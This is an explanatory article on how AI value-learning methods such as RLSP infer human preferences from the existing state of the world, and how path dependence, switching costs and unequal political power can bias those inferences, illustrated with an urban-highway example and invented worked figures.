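# How path dependence and power distort what an AI learns about values from the status quo

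## What does it mean to learn values from the status quo?

Value learning means having an artificial intelligence (AI) system infer what people want from evidence, instead of giving it a complete specification. Most of the evidence comes from what people do or say. Some researchers have proposed also using the status quo, meaning the physical layouts, technologies, laws, institutions and habits that exist now. They argue that because people made these things, they carry information about what people want. But arrangements also survive for reasons that have little to do with anyone wanting them.

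Suppose an AI system helps a city plan its transport. Its maps and budgets show an elevated highway that has crossed the city centre for sixty years, and that the city has repaired but never removed. Residents may value the highway, since a city that disliked it had sixty years to take it down. Or officials in the 1960s may have built it through a district whose residents had little say, and removal may have cost too much ever since. The highway would look the same in either case, but a planner that assumes the first explanation may recommend a second highway across town.

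### Reward functions and how to infer them

A reward function is a rule that scores states of the world, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. Anything the rule omits doesn't affect the score, so the system has no reason to protect it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, and so does better by serving quickly. Its reward gives it no reason to avoid damaging the wine cabinet as it hurries. It might also do other things that the diners don't want and nobody thought to forbid, such as tracking oil over the furniture or splitting one dish into several smaller ones to collect more points.

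Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it. If a commuter drives ten minutes out of the way every weekday to pass a school, a reward function that includes getting a child to class explains the route better than one that includes only travel time. The system has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah recalled on the podcast AXRP (2020) that the existing techniques had all assumed optimal behaviour, which Shah called "clearly false". But relaxing that assumption makes the evidence more ambiguous. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that once people can have false beliefs and biases, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Someone who walks to a closed café may love coffee or may only have misremembered the opening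 hours.

What counts as a want also needs defining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which covers training a system against a learned model of people's preferences, acknowledges that its whole account assumes human preferences exist in some form. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define values. For the highway example, it is enough to say that residents want something if they prefer it to stated alternatives, so the planner's choice of which alternatives to state matters a good deal.

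### Why the existing world looks like good evidence

One advantage of learning values from the status quo is that it takes less of people's time than asking them what they want. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) notes that teaching a simulated cheetah just to run forward, by having a person compare video clips, takes 750 comparisons. The city's street plan already exists, so an AI can learn from it without taking up residents' time.

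The status quo also reflects preferences that nobody thinks to state. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily forget to mention preferences their surroundings already satisfy. In their standard example, Alice asks a robot to cross a room in her home to a purple door, but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, it would already be broken, and if she hadn't cared, it would probably have been broken by accident. Since the vase is intact, the robot can infer that she wants it to stay that way. A city likewise satisfies many preferences that its residents hardly ever state, such as wanting ambulances to be able to reach the hospital.

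The effort behind the current state of the world is also evidence of what people value. Lindner and Shah give the example of finding an elaborate house of cards in a room. Even a visitor who has never seen one knows not to knock it down, because somebody must have worked hard to build it and is unlikely to have done so without caring about it. A basket of apples beside an apple tree supports the same inference, since someone had to put the apples there. Dust on a vase is weak evidence of what its owner wants, because it settles without anyone's effort.

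Shah and colleagues write that the environment a robot enters is "already optimized for what humans want". Their method, reward learning by simulating the past, infers which preferences would have led people to leave the world in its present state.

The vase is an easier case, though. Alice could easily have broken it on any afternoon, so its survival is evidence of what she wants. She also has the room to herself, so it's clear whose preferences the room reflects. But removing the highway would take a great deal of money and years of disruption, and no single resident decides. Effort is also a poorer guide to what people want from the highway. Most of the work was done sixty years ago, much of it by people under orders, and a city that repairs the deck today may only be trying to keep it from collapsing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they suggest, as future work, modelling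 an environment shaped by several people with different goals.

### Three explanations for anything that exists

Economists have argued for decades about a similar question, which is why countries have the institutions they have. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, sort the answers into four groups. Three of them apply to highways as well as to property law and serfdom, with little adjustment: people want the arrangement, it is left over from the past, or powerful people wanted it.

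The efficient institutions view, as Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson call it, is the purest form of the explanation from wants. On this view, a society ends up with whatever arrangement yields the largest total benefit, because those who lose from a worse one could pay the others to change it. If the highway's noise and fumes harmed its neighbours more than the road benefited drivers, the neighbours would pay the drivers to give it up. Some people could still lose, since the claim concerns only the total. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson remark that economists commonly assume an institution is efficient and then ask what circumstances would make it so. An AI that infers what people want from a street plan reasons in much the same way, and this can lead to odd conclusions. One well-known account treats serfdom as an efficient contract, in which lords supplied protection and serfs supplied labour.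 Marxist historians saw it as a way to extract rent from peasants. An observer who knew only the first theory would take the long life of serfdom as a sign that it suited the serfs.

The explanation from history relies on path dependence, in which an outcome depends on early events or their order, and not only on present wants and conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have usually favoured something broader. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Two mechanisms keep such accidents in place. The first is sunk infrastructure, durable works whose cost nobody can recover, so that using them for another year is cheaper than replacing them. The second is lock-in, in which an arrangement persists because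 leaving it is costly or because many people would have to move together. Stephenson's original rails wore out long ago, but new track had to fit the existing wheels, and new wheels had to fit the existing track. An urban highway can become locked in the same way once there are car parks by its ramps, warehouses near its exits, and suburbs whose residents bought their houses expecting to drive on it.

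Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson accept that accidents matter but find this explanation incomplete. They argue that persistence is itself a choice, since people could decide to change the arrangement. Japan after the Meiji restoration and Turkey under Mustafa Kemal, for example, replaced their legal systems outright. This is a good reason not to dismiss the highway as a mere leftover. Over sixty years the city probably had several chances to reconsider it, and its failure to act is evidence of something, though perhaps only of how hard it would have been to act.

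The status quo may also be evidence of who decides. On the social conflict view, which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson favour, the groups that hold political power choose the arrangements that benefit them most, whether or not those arrangements are best overall. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, highlights the result that societies sometimes choose institutions that are inefficient for social welfare. A person's or group's influence weight is how much their wants affect an outcome. If downtown merchants and suburban commuters had large influence weights when a city chose the route of a road, and tenants along it had almost none, then the road mostly reflects what the merchants and commuters wanted. We can't infer from the tenants' small influence weight how much their sleep ought to matter.

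The tenants may not buy the others out, contrary to what the efficient view predicts, because the deal would be difficult to organise and pay for. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson point to a further problem, commitment. Courts enforce private contracts, but no court can make those who hold political power use it as they promised or compensate those who gave it up. Such promises depend on goodwill, so bargains that would leave everyone better off fail.

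Their remaining family of explanations is ideology, or belief. Leaders may have sincerely thought the highway would revive the centre, and been wrong. This case is difficult for value learning because the leaders wanted a lively downtown, and a planner that infers they wanted an elevated road has mistaken the means for the end.

A single highway can have all of these causes in turn. Officials believe in it, influential groups settle the route, the cost of removing it keeps it in place, and by the third decade many residents rely on it. What residents want may change too. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes institutions and values as a "joint equilibrium", in which each helps sustain the other. People who grew up beside the ramps may see driving as the natural way to get to work. They do prefer it, but partly because they grew up with the highway.

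### Wanting it kept and choosing it afresh

Even a planner that knew exactly whose wants to count could ask two different questions about them. One is whether residents want to keep the highway, given that it exists. The other is whether, with the same wants and knowledge, they would choose to build it if the site were clear and there were nothing to undo. In everyday speech, "people want the highway" can mean either.

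Bostrom and Ord (2006) use the American attachment to feet and pounds as an example in *The Reversal Test*. They write that few people doubt the metric system is better, but that it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, because the cost of the transition might exceed the gain. The cost of moving from the present arrangement to another is called a switching cost, and because of it a person can defend keeping an arrangement without believing it is the best one.

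Invented figures can illustrate this for the highway. Suppose all residents count equally and the planner measures everything in millions of dollars over the next thirty years.

| | Highway | Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to residents | 500 | 650 |
| Cost on a cleared site | 800 | 100 |
| Net benefit if choosing afresh | −300 | 550 |
| Cost with the highway already standing | 50 (repairs) | 400 (demolition and building) |
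| Net benefit today | 450 | 250 |

Residents in this city are right to keep the highway, even though they like the boulevard better and would choose it by a wide margin on a cleared site. Keeping the highway makes sense because somebody else already spent $800 million on it in the 1960s. That reason lasts only until the deck wears out and the city has to demolish the highway anyway. Rebuilding it would then cost $1.1 billion, while the boulevard would still cost $400 million, so the same residents, with the same preferences, would replace the highway with the boulevard.

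Businesses behave similarly. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) shows that when entering and leaving a market both cost money and prices are uncertain, the price at which a firm will enter is well above the price at which it will leave. At prices between the two, active firms stay in and idle firms stay out, even though they face the same market. The gap is considerable even when the sunk costs are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) adds that firms can run at a loss for long periods before they close. A firm's survival is therefore weak evidence that its owners would open it today.

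Besides money, the wish to keep what already exists also separates the two answers. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) examines the idea that people can have reason to preserve a valuable thing even when something equally good or better could replace it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen based this idea on respect for the thing itself. In his view, someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly finer one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty. Samuel Scheffler, also a philosopher, bases it on people's attachment to what they already value. Few residents may feel this way about a viaduct, but many do about a market hall or an old neighbourhood, and a planner that ignored the feeling would misjudge what they want. This kind of attachment is a reason to keep the particular thing, but not to build another.

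Nebel also finds an awkward consequence in Cohen's version. If an Oxford college has just changed its character beyond recognition, the principle supports keeping the changed college, as long as it still has some value of its own, and gives no reason to restore the old one. In a city, the principle would protect whatever stands there now, including things that replaced something people cherished.

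The remaining source of the gap is error. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They distinguish it from people's growing fond of what they have, which need not be irrational. The planner has to make the same distinction, which will be hard because a resident who would miss the highway and a resident who merely overrates the dangers of change vote the same way.

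Real cities sometimes decide whether to keep a highway. In July 2026 Milwaukee's mayor gave up a plan to tear one down, which Short (2026) reported with evident disapproval in *Milwaukee Mayor Abandons Highway Teardown To Calm Irrational Fears Of Driver Class*. That November demolition work began on Interstate 81 in Syracuse, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Highway Boondoggles Archives*. A map of either city from a year earlier would have shown a highway in place.

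To advise on whether to demolish the highway, the planner needs to know whether residents want to keep it, and switching costs and residents' attachments properly count toward that answer. To design a new district, or a road to replace a worn-out one, it needs to know what residents would choose if they were starting afresh. The highway's sixty years of survival are mainly evidence about whether residents want to keep it, and even for that question the planner must first allow for who had the power to decide. If the planner takes the highway's survival as evidence that residents like urban highways and routes one through the new district, it may be making a mistake, because residents may only have wanted to avoid the costs of demolition.

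## How do AI methods infer preferences from the world as it is?

The robot has never seen Alice cross her room. It sees only the state of the room on the day it arrives. Reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP) accounts for the missing history by considering every way Alice could have brought the room to that state.

### From a snapshot to a reward function

Shah and colleagues keep the problem small enough to solve exactly. One person, Alice, has acted in the room for a fixed number of steps, T. The robot knows every state the room could be in, and it knows the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the room. It also has a list of features to look for, such as the number of broken vases, which the researchers wrote by hand. Alice's reward in a state is a weighted sum of its features:

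r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here s is a state, f(s) lists the values of its features, and θ (theta) lists their weights. A weight of −3 on broken vases means that Alice loses three points for every step that a vase is broken. The robot knows f and has to find θ.

It also needs a model of how Alice acts on her reward. If the model allowed only perfect choices, a single clumsy step would rule out the true reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

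π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The left side is the probability that Alice takes action a in state s, given her weights. The sum runs over every action a′ open to her. Q(s, a) measures how well she can expect to do from now on if she starts with a, and the program computes it backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, so this term contains the dynamics. V(s) measures how good it is to be in s, and is zero once no steps remain. Alice picks almost at random between two actions with nearly equal Q, but nearly always takes the better one if its Q is much higher.

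A possible past, written τ (tau), is a sequence of states and actions that ends in the snapshot, s₀. Its probability is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the chance that Alice acted as she did and the chance that the room responded as it did:

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × Π π(a | s, θ) P(s′ | s, a)

The robot didn't see which past occurred, so it adds up the probabilities of all of them, and then chooses the weights that make the total as large as possible:

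p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s₀

best θ = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

In practice, the program starts with a guess at θ and improves it in small steps. For each possible past, it works out which change in the weights would make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a change more when its past is more probable given the snapshot and the current guess. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one best set, but they found it noisy and slow.

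An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has had more chances to break it. In an invented example, she has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally quick routes, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, and the vase survives all ten crossings with probability 1 in 1,024. If she would lose three points by breaking it, she takes the safe route about 95 per cent of the time, and the vase survives with probability 0.62. An intact vase is therefore about 630 times as likely if she cares, compared with less than twice as likely after a single crossing.

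Nearly all of that factor of 630 comes from the assumption that Alice had ten separate chances to break the vase. A planner that reasoned this way about the elevated highway, and left out the cost of removing it, would count each of the sixty years people were stuck with it as evidence that they approved of it.

### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tried the method in gridworlds, which are simple maps that a simulated robot crosses one square at a time. They couldn't just have the robot maximise the inferred reward. The snapshot usually scores highest under that reward, so the robot would stand still. Instead they gave it a task whose stated reward omitted something Alice wanted, and had it pursue a combination:

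final θ = θ from the snapshot + λ × θ from the task

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the stated task gets. The researchers tuned it and compared RLSP with three simpler robots. One followed only the stated task. Another was penalized for any change in the features of the room. The last used relative reachability, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

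| Test | Task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full task stated | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, part of the task stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
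| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalized for any change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stops moving. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. Knowing the dynamics mainly helps the robot separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway.

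In the apple test, the robot has no stated task. It finds two apples in a basket near three trees. The basket was empty when Alice began, so the robot infers that she likes apples in baskets. It then harvests more, which none of the simpler robots do.

In the battery test, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within ten steps, and one of the two batteries in the room is gone. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train running and also that she dislikes batteries, because either preference explains the snapshot almost equally well. The robot behaves correctly here despite the mistake, but it might not in a house where the smoke alarm also needed batteries.

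In the first vase example, RLSP similarly infers a slight liking for carpet as well as a dislike of broken vases. It infers the liking only because the paths to the door usually cross some carpet. This spurious liking disappears when the researchers don't tell the robot where Alice started, because it then has to consider many more routes.

RLSP fails when the vase stands far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would have had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot walks straight through it. Both penalty methods avoid it. Here too, RLSP does better when it is not given Alice's starting position, since some of the pasts it then considers would have taken her past the vase. The researchers designed these rooms to display the method's properties, so the successes are weak evidence of how often it would work in a real house. The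 failure is more likely to generalize, because in any setting a thing's survival is informative only if somebody could have ended it.

The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes too few steps, it stays unsure of her reward, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too many, it draws stronger conclusions about what not to do, because the vase would have survived more chances to be broken, but weaker conclusions about what to do. If Alice has gathered only two apples in a hundred steps, she can't care much for apples. In the battery room, a hundred-step past makes little sense under any reward function, because Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step to put the battery in. Shah and colleagues find that performance then falls gradually toward that of a robot that follows only the stated task.

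A planner that reasoned the same way about an old city would be biased toward what already exists. The longer the history it assumed, the more confident it would be that residents want the highway left alone, and the less it would think they want anything they have been slow to build.

### Where the assumptions fail

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, because nobody can list every state of a real house, let alone a city, and the robot can't learn the dynamics from one snapshot. They also say that the two parts of the robot's reward tend to conflict, since the part inferred from the snapshot rewards keeping things as they are and a task usually requires changing something. Adding the two parts together is a makeshift solution, and they suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. They are also unsure whether a robot should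 act on tasks it has only inferred, because it might pick apples when Alice has asked for something else.

RLSP also misses preferences for things that no one brought about. Everybody prefers air with oxygen in it, but human action didn't put the oxygen there, so RLSP would not infer the preference. Shah has noted that the method might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because human action has raised its level. People burned fuel for heat and transport, and the carbon dioxide was a by-product.

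Shah has described other failures. A robot that doesn't know that dust settles by itself will conclude that Alice keeps her vase dusty on purpose. In the model, Alice's plans also end at the snapshot, so a robot that arrives the day before she moves house may infer that she loves having cardboard boxes in the living room. Shah calls this a modeling mistake that the team noticed too late to redo the work, and says it would be better to model her plans as continuing.

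Better knowledge of the world would fix the dust problem, and Shah expects capable AI systems to have it, since how dust behaves is a matter of fact, not values. Shah is less confident about the list of features, which may already reflect what people care about. Knowing more physics would not solve two other problems. RLSP assumes one person with fixed wants, but billions of people share the real world, and their wants differ and change. The method also has no term for how much each person's wants shaped the snapshot.

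For reasons like these, Shah says nobody should use the inferred preferences as a utility function, a complete score for an AI to maximise. Unless the AI has a good model of people's mistakes, it can't do better than people have already done, and will mostly leave the world as it found it. Shah's more modest aim is to prevent some bad outcomes and pick up some common sense without asking more of human supervisors. On that view, the highway's survival would be a reason for the planner to check with residents before recommending demolition.

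### From gridworlds to kitchen shelves

Later work removed some of the technical limits. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) placed the snapshot in a general scheme that also covers demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off. The scheme treats every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" translates each option into sequences of events that a reward function can score. For the snapshot, which they call the initial state, the options are all the states the world could have been in. The grounding function maps each state to the histories that end in it, all weighted equally. In their example, a robot that sees a pristine carpet beside a paved path can infer that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

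The probability of the observed state s is then

P(s | r) = exp(β × average r of histories ending in s) / Σ exp(β × average r of histories ending in s′)

where β (beta) measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and the sum runs over all possible states s′. Jeon and colleagues describe this as almost the same as RLSP, but the difference can be large. RLSP counts how many pasts lead to a state and how likely each one is. The newer formula averages their rewards. Suppose the only options are an intact vase and a broken one. An indifferent Alice then "chooses" the intact vase half the time, however often she has walked past it, so its survival can never favour caring by more than two to one. In the ten-crossing example RLSP made the ratio 630. Neither figure is right in general, but the contrast shows how much the conclusion owes to the model of what else could have happened. Jeon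 and colleagues themselves warn that when the options are implicit, the robot may get them wrong and infer a worse reward. A planner that lists "no highway" among the options has assumed that the city could have chosen it.

The 2021 version by Lindner and Shah, called Deep RLSP, removed the need to enumerate every possible past. Their program learns to simulate events backwards from a given state by predicting the action that came just before it and the state before that action. It then simulates forwards from the starting point it reached, with Alice acting on the current estimate of her reward, and compares the two runs. If the vase is intact in the backward run but gets broken in the forward run, the program raises the reward for intact vases. It repeats this until the two runs agree, starting with very short pasts and gradually lengthening them.

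Lindner and Shah tested the program on simulated machines, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single state in which the cheetah balanced on its front leg, the program inferred how it must have launched itself there and learned to do the same. The state included the speeds of the joints as well as their positions, which made the task easier than working from a photograph. The program also learned its own features, but from a separate set of recorded movements, because one state contains too little information. If it had learned them from the observed state, it could have given that state a reward of one and every other state zero. That reward function would explain any state perfectly, but it would amount to a pure preference for the status quo.

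In one example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A program can hardly infer from the room alone how clean he would like it to be, and more computing power doesn't help.

Recent robotics research has used the idea in a narrower form, usually without simulating any past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, tested how well a program can put away household objects by looking at how their owner has arranged others. They had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects online, in settings such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They then removed objects from one arrangement, showed the program the other five, and had it put the missing objects back. Their own program uses a language model, GPT-4, to turn the earlier arrangements into rules that allow several places for the same object, because people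 were flexible about where things went. For example, someone may keep the peanut butter on different shelves at different times and still prefer it next to the bread.

This program put 59 per cent of objects where the person had put them. Another system that used both earlier and current arrangements scored 53 per cent, and one that was given a single earlier arrangement scored 44 per cent. A system that used only the current arrangement scored 37 per cent, and 31 per cent in unfamiliar kinds of furniture. That last system also lacked a large language model, which may explain part of the gap, and all the scores would probably be higher with today's models. Still, the results fit the general complaint about snapshots, since it takes several arrangements by the same person to show what varies. Ramachandruni and Chernova also found that accidents, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could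 distort the rules their program inferred.

These conditions were favourable for inferring preferences from arrangements, because each person worked alone on a virtual shelf, where moving a jar takes almost no effort. In a shared kitchen, the pans may be where they are because the previous tenant installed the hooks there, or because the tallest person in the house put them away.

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to separate four of the reasons behind an arrangement: the place is practical, it is convenient by habit, similar things belong together, and common sense puts the object there. Separating habit from practicality is useful here because a habit can outlive the reason for it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) relies less on the scene. Its model is given examples of what a user has done before, along with the current instruction and surroundings, and picks the preference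 that matters for the task from a fixed list, so it can't find a preference that isn't on the list.

### Learning what a society wants from its laws

Kitchen shelves reflect the wants of one household. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems learn the values of a whole society from its law, a part of the status quo that people wrote down on purpose. Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argues for this in *Law Informs Code* (2022). He starts from the same difficulty as Shah and colleagues, that nobody can state in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation. Legislators and the parties to a contract can't foresee every case either. Lawyers have long dealt with this by writing standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, and letting courts work out what they require as cases arise.

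Under the proposal, an AI could borrow the law's methods, for example by putting its user's interests before its own, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. It could also use the content of public law as evidence of what a society values, and only this second use resembles learning from the status quo. Nay describes public law as a "knowledge base of democratically endorsed values", attached to particular actions in particular circumstances. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests that the public thinks the risk outweighs the convenience.

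Nay prefers law to other sources of values because of its legitimacy. A developer could instead survey the public, pay people to label situations as ethical or unethical, or write down its own beliefs, but none of these methods comes with an accepted procedure for combining the views of people who disagree. In a democracy, the legislature does this by voting, and when the meaning of a statute is in doubt, a court gives an answer that an AI's interpretation can be checked against. Nay concludes that law is the most legitimate source of societal values available, though "not a perfect aggregation of citizen preferences".

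Law does avoid several of RLSP's problems. Many people make it, rather than Alice alone, and legislatures amend it as opinions change. Statutes often state their purpose, and judges give reasons. A temporary measure may include an expiry date, which makes a reader less likely to mistake it for a permanent wish, the mistake the robot makes with the moving boxes. But not every rule expresses a value. Nay has acknowledged elsewhere that some laws merely coordinate behaviour, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A program that inferred from British traffic law that people in Britain value driving on the left would repeat the carpet mistake.

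Two papers from 2026 build on this idea. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* holds that law and alignment have the same structure, and recommends combining general principles with worked cases that show how to extend them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues survey the field and repeat the argument from legitimacy. They contrast lawmaking, which is at least in principle public and accountable, with companies' own documents on how their AI systems should behave. They add that legislatures and courts keep revising the law, so the developer of an AI that follows it doesn't have to revise the target, although someone still has to get the new law into the system.

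### Does legitimacy answer the worry about influence?

Nay acknowledges that law reflects "the path-dependent structure of political power within a society". That phrase covers both distortions in the highway example, the one from history and the one from influence. He still considers law the most democratic record there is, and says an AI can learn from it "if properly parsed". Elsewhere he has argued that although special interests sway legislation, legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their seats, so statutes work rather like a summary of the polls.

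The comparison has some force, because a company that writes its own list of values gives its staff nearly all of the influence and most of the public none. But law can be the best available source and still be inaccurate, and the electoral argument is weakest for the people an AI is most likely to misjudge. A legislator can ignore tenants who don't vote, or who are too few to affect the result, and still be re-elected. To interpret the law properly, an AI would therefore have to work out how much influence each group had on each statute, just as the planner would for the street plan. The text of a statute seldom includes this information.

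Nay's appeal to legitimacy gives an AI a strong reason to respect the law, but a much weaker reason to treat the law as a record of what people want. Suppose the city council of the 1960s approved the highway by a lawful vote after a public hearing. That gave officials the authority to build it, and people who lost the argument may have had a duty to accept the result. But the vote doesn't make it likely that the tenants along the route wanted a highway.

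Kolt and colleagues mostly make the safer claim that legal compliance is a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour. Part of their reasoning is that law doesn't address many moral questions and encodes only a small part of what a community values. An AI that avoids fraud because it is illegal doesn't need to infer how much the public dislikes fraud.

Relying on law raises questions about power, even if law serves only as a lower bound. Kolt and colleagues say that an AI should clearly refuse to comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, but they are less sure what it should do when a law only reflects or deepens existing inequalities. An AI could magnify the bias by applying such a law everywhere, or erode the rule of law by choosing which laws to follow. They mention international human rights as a possible standard for such cases. They also worry about regulatory capture, in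 which businesses shape the laws meant to restrain them, and about AI systems that help write the laws they will later follow. An AI that inferred human preferences from laws written this way would partly be learning from the output of other AIs.

One of their examples is a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They leave open whether an AI should uphold the law. An AI that did uphold it would still have to decide separately what to learn from it. It could calculate the tax as the statute requires without concluding that a loss to the minority matters less than the same loss to others.

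## How do history and power bias the inference?

An AI that uses the status quo to infer what people want reasons from an effect to one of its causes. Whether it infers correctly depends on what it assumes about the other causes.

### The causes of a standing highway

A causal graph represents such assumptions as arrows. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. For the highway, arrows point to the status quo from residents' wants, from history (including everything the city has built around the road) and from influence.

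History and influence may also affect what people want, so the graph may need arrows from both to wants. Residents may have come to like driving to work after doing it for decades, and a carmaker with friends on the council may also have paid for the advertisements that made people want cars. The graph doesn't need a separate arrow from the highway back to wants, because today's highway is part of the history that affects later wants.

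A confounder influences both the presumed cause and the observed effect. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the problem this creates for systems that learn from records of past decisions, where an unrecorded factor can affect both the action and the reward and so create a spurious association between them. In the highway graph, the carmaker is a confounder because it influences both what residents want and whether the highway is built. If an AI compares a hundred cities and finds more highways where people like driving, carmakers' campaigns could have produced that pattern even if every council ignored its residents. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that observation alone can't settle such cases and that people run experiments to resolve them. A planner, however, can't build highways in fifty randomly chosen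 cities to see whether residents' tastes change.

The cost of demolition works differently, because it keeps the highway standing but need not affect whether residents like it. If it doesn't, it is only an omitted cause. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out a cause that is unrelated to the one under study makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The same omission can bias value learning, because a regression estimates how strongly one thing affects another, whereas a value learner assumes that strength and infers the size of the cause. Someone who infers how hard a child kicked a ball from how far it rolled will overestimate the kick if they don't know that the ground slopes downhill, even though the slope had no effect on the kick. Watching more balls won't correct the error if they all roll down the same hill. Switching costs create the same problem because they nearly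 always favour what already exists.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the medical records leave out blood pressure, inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. The records fit equally well with doctors who are nearly always right. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

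Benac and colleagues estimate how much is missing from the records. Their program first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded decisions, then the smallest case-by-case adjustments that would make the remaining decisions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the doctors knew something the records omit. But the method relies on similar patients receiving different treatments. If high demolition costs had led every city to keep its highway every year, the decisions would be consistent. The program would need no adjustments and would infer that cities prefer to keep their highways.

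### Thirty chances to switch

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A city reviews an arrangement once a year for thirty years and keeps it every time. Let d be the arrangement's advantage over the best alternative, as residents see it, and let c be the cost of switching, in the same units. The probability that the city keeps the arrangement in any one year is

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + c)))

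This is the choice rule Shah and colleagues assume for Alice, applied to two options. An AI has to infer whether residents mildly like the arrangement (d = +1) or mildly dislike it (d = −1).

| | Yearly chance of staying if d = +1 | Yearly chance of staying if d = −1 | Chance of staying all 30 years if d = +1 | Chance of staying all 30 years if d = −1 | Odds for d = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
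| Switching cost ignored (c = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00008 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹³ to 1 |
| Switching cost included (c = 5) | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 1.6 to 1 |

With c ignored, each year multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so thirty years multiply them by e³⁰, about ten trillion. With c = 5, each year multiplies them by only 1.016, and the city would have to keep the arrangement for about 290 years before the odds reached 100 to 1.

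Suppose that c is 5 and that residents dislike the arrangement. It still has a 58 per cent chance of surviving all thirty years, and if it does, an AI that ignores c will be almost certain that residents like it.

The first row of the table contains a warning. Under a model without switching costs, the arrangement has only about one chance in 12,000 of lasting thirty years, even if residents like it. An AI that checked how well its better hypothesis predicted the facts would notice that something was wrong. But if the AI could choose any value for d, it would remove the warning by raising d to 6 or more, and conclude that residents love the arrangement.

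Thirty independent reviews is also a generous assumption, because a council may go decades without putting the highway on its agenda. If the question came up only three times, the odds would be about 20 to 1 even with no switching cost.

The formula contains only the sum of d and c, so a city with d = +1 and no switching cost behaves exactly like one with d = −1 and a switching cost of 2. Watching the city stay, for however many years, can't tell the two apart. Economists who study brand loyalty have the same problem. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) notes that choices reveal only differences in utility between the options, so a researcher has to restrict the switching costs in some way before estimating them. In the same model, forming a habit is equivalent to facing a switching cost, as long as the cost of moving to a brand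 doesn't depend on which brand the shopper leaves. For example, a shopper who has grown fond of a coffee may buy the same one as a shopper who doesn't want the trouble of trying another. Similarly, behaviour may not show whether history affects the highway decision through residents' wants or only through their costs, although there is other evidence that wants adapt.

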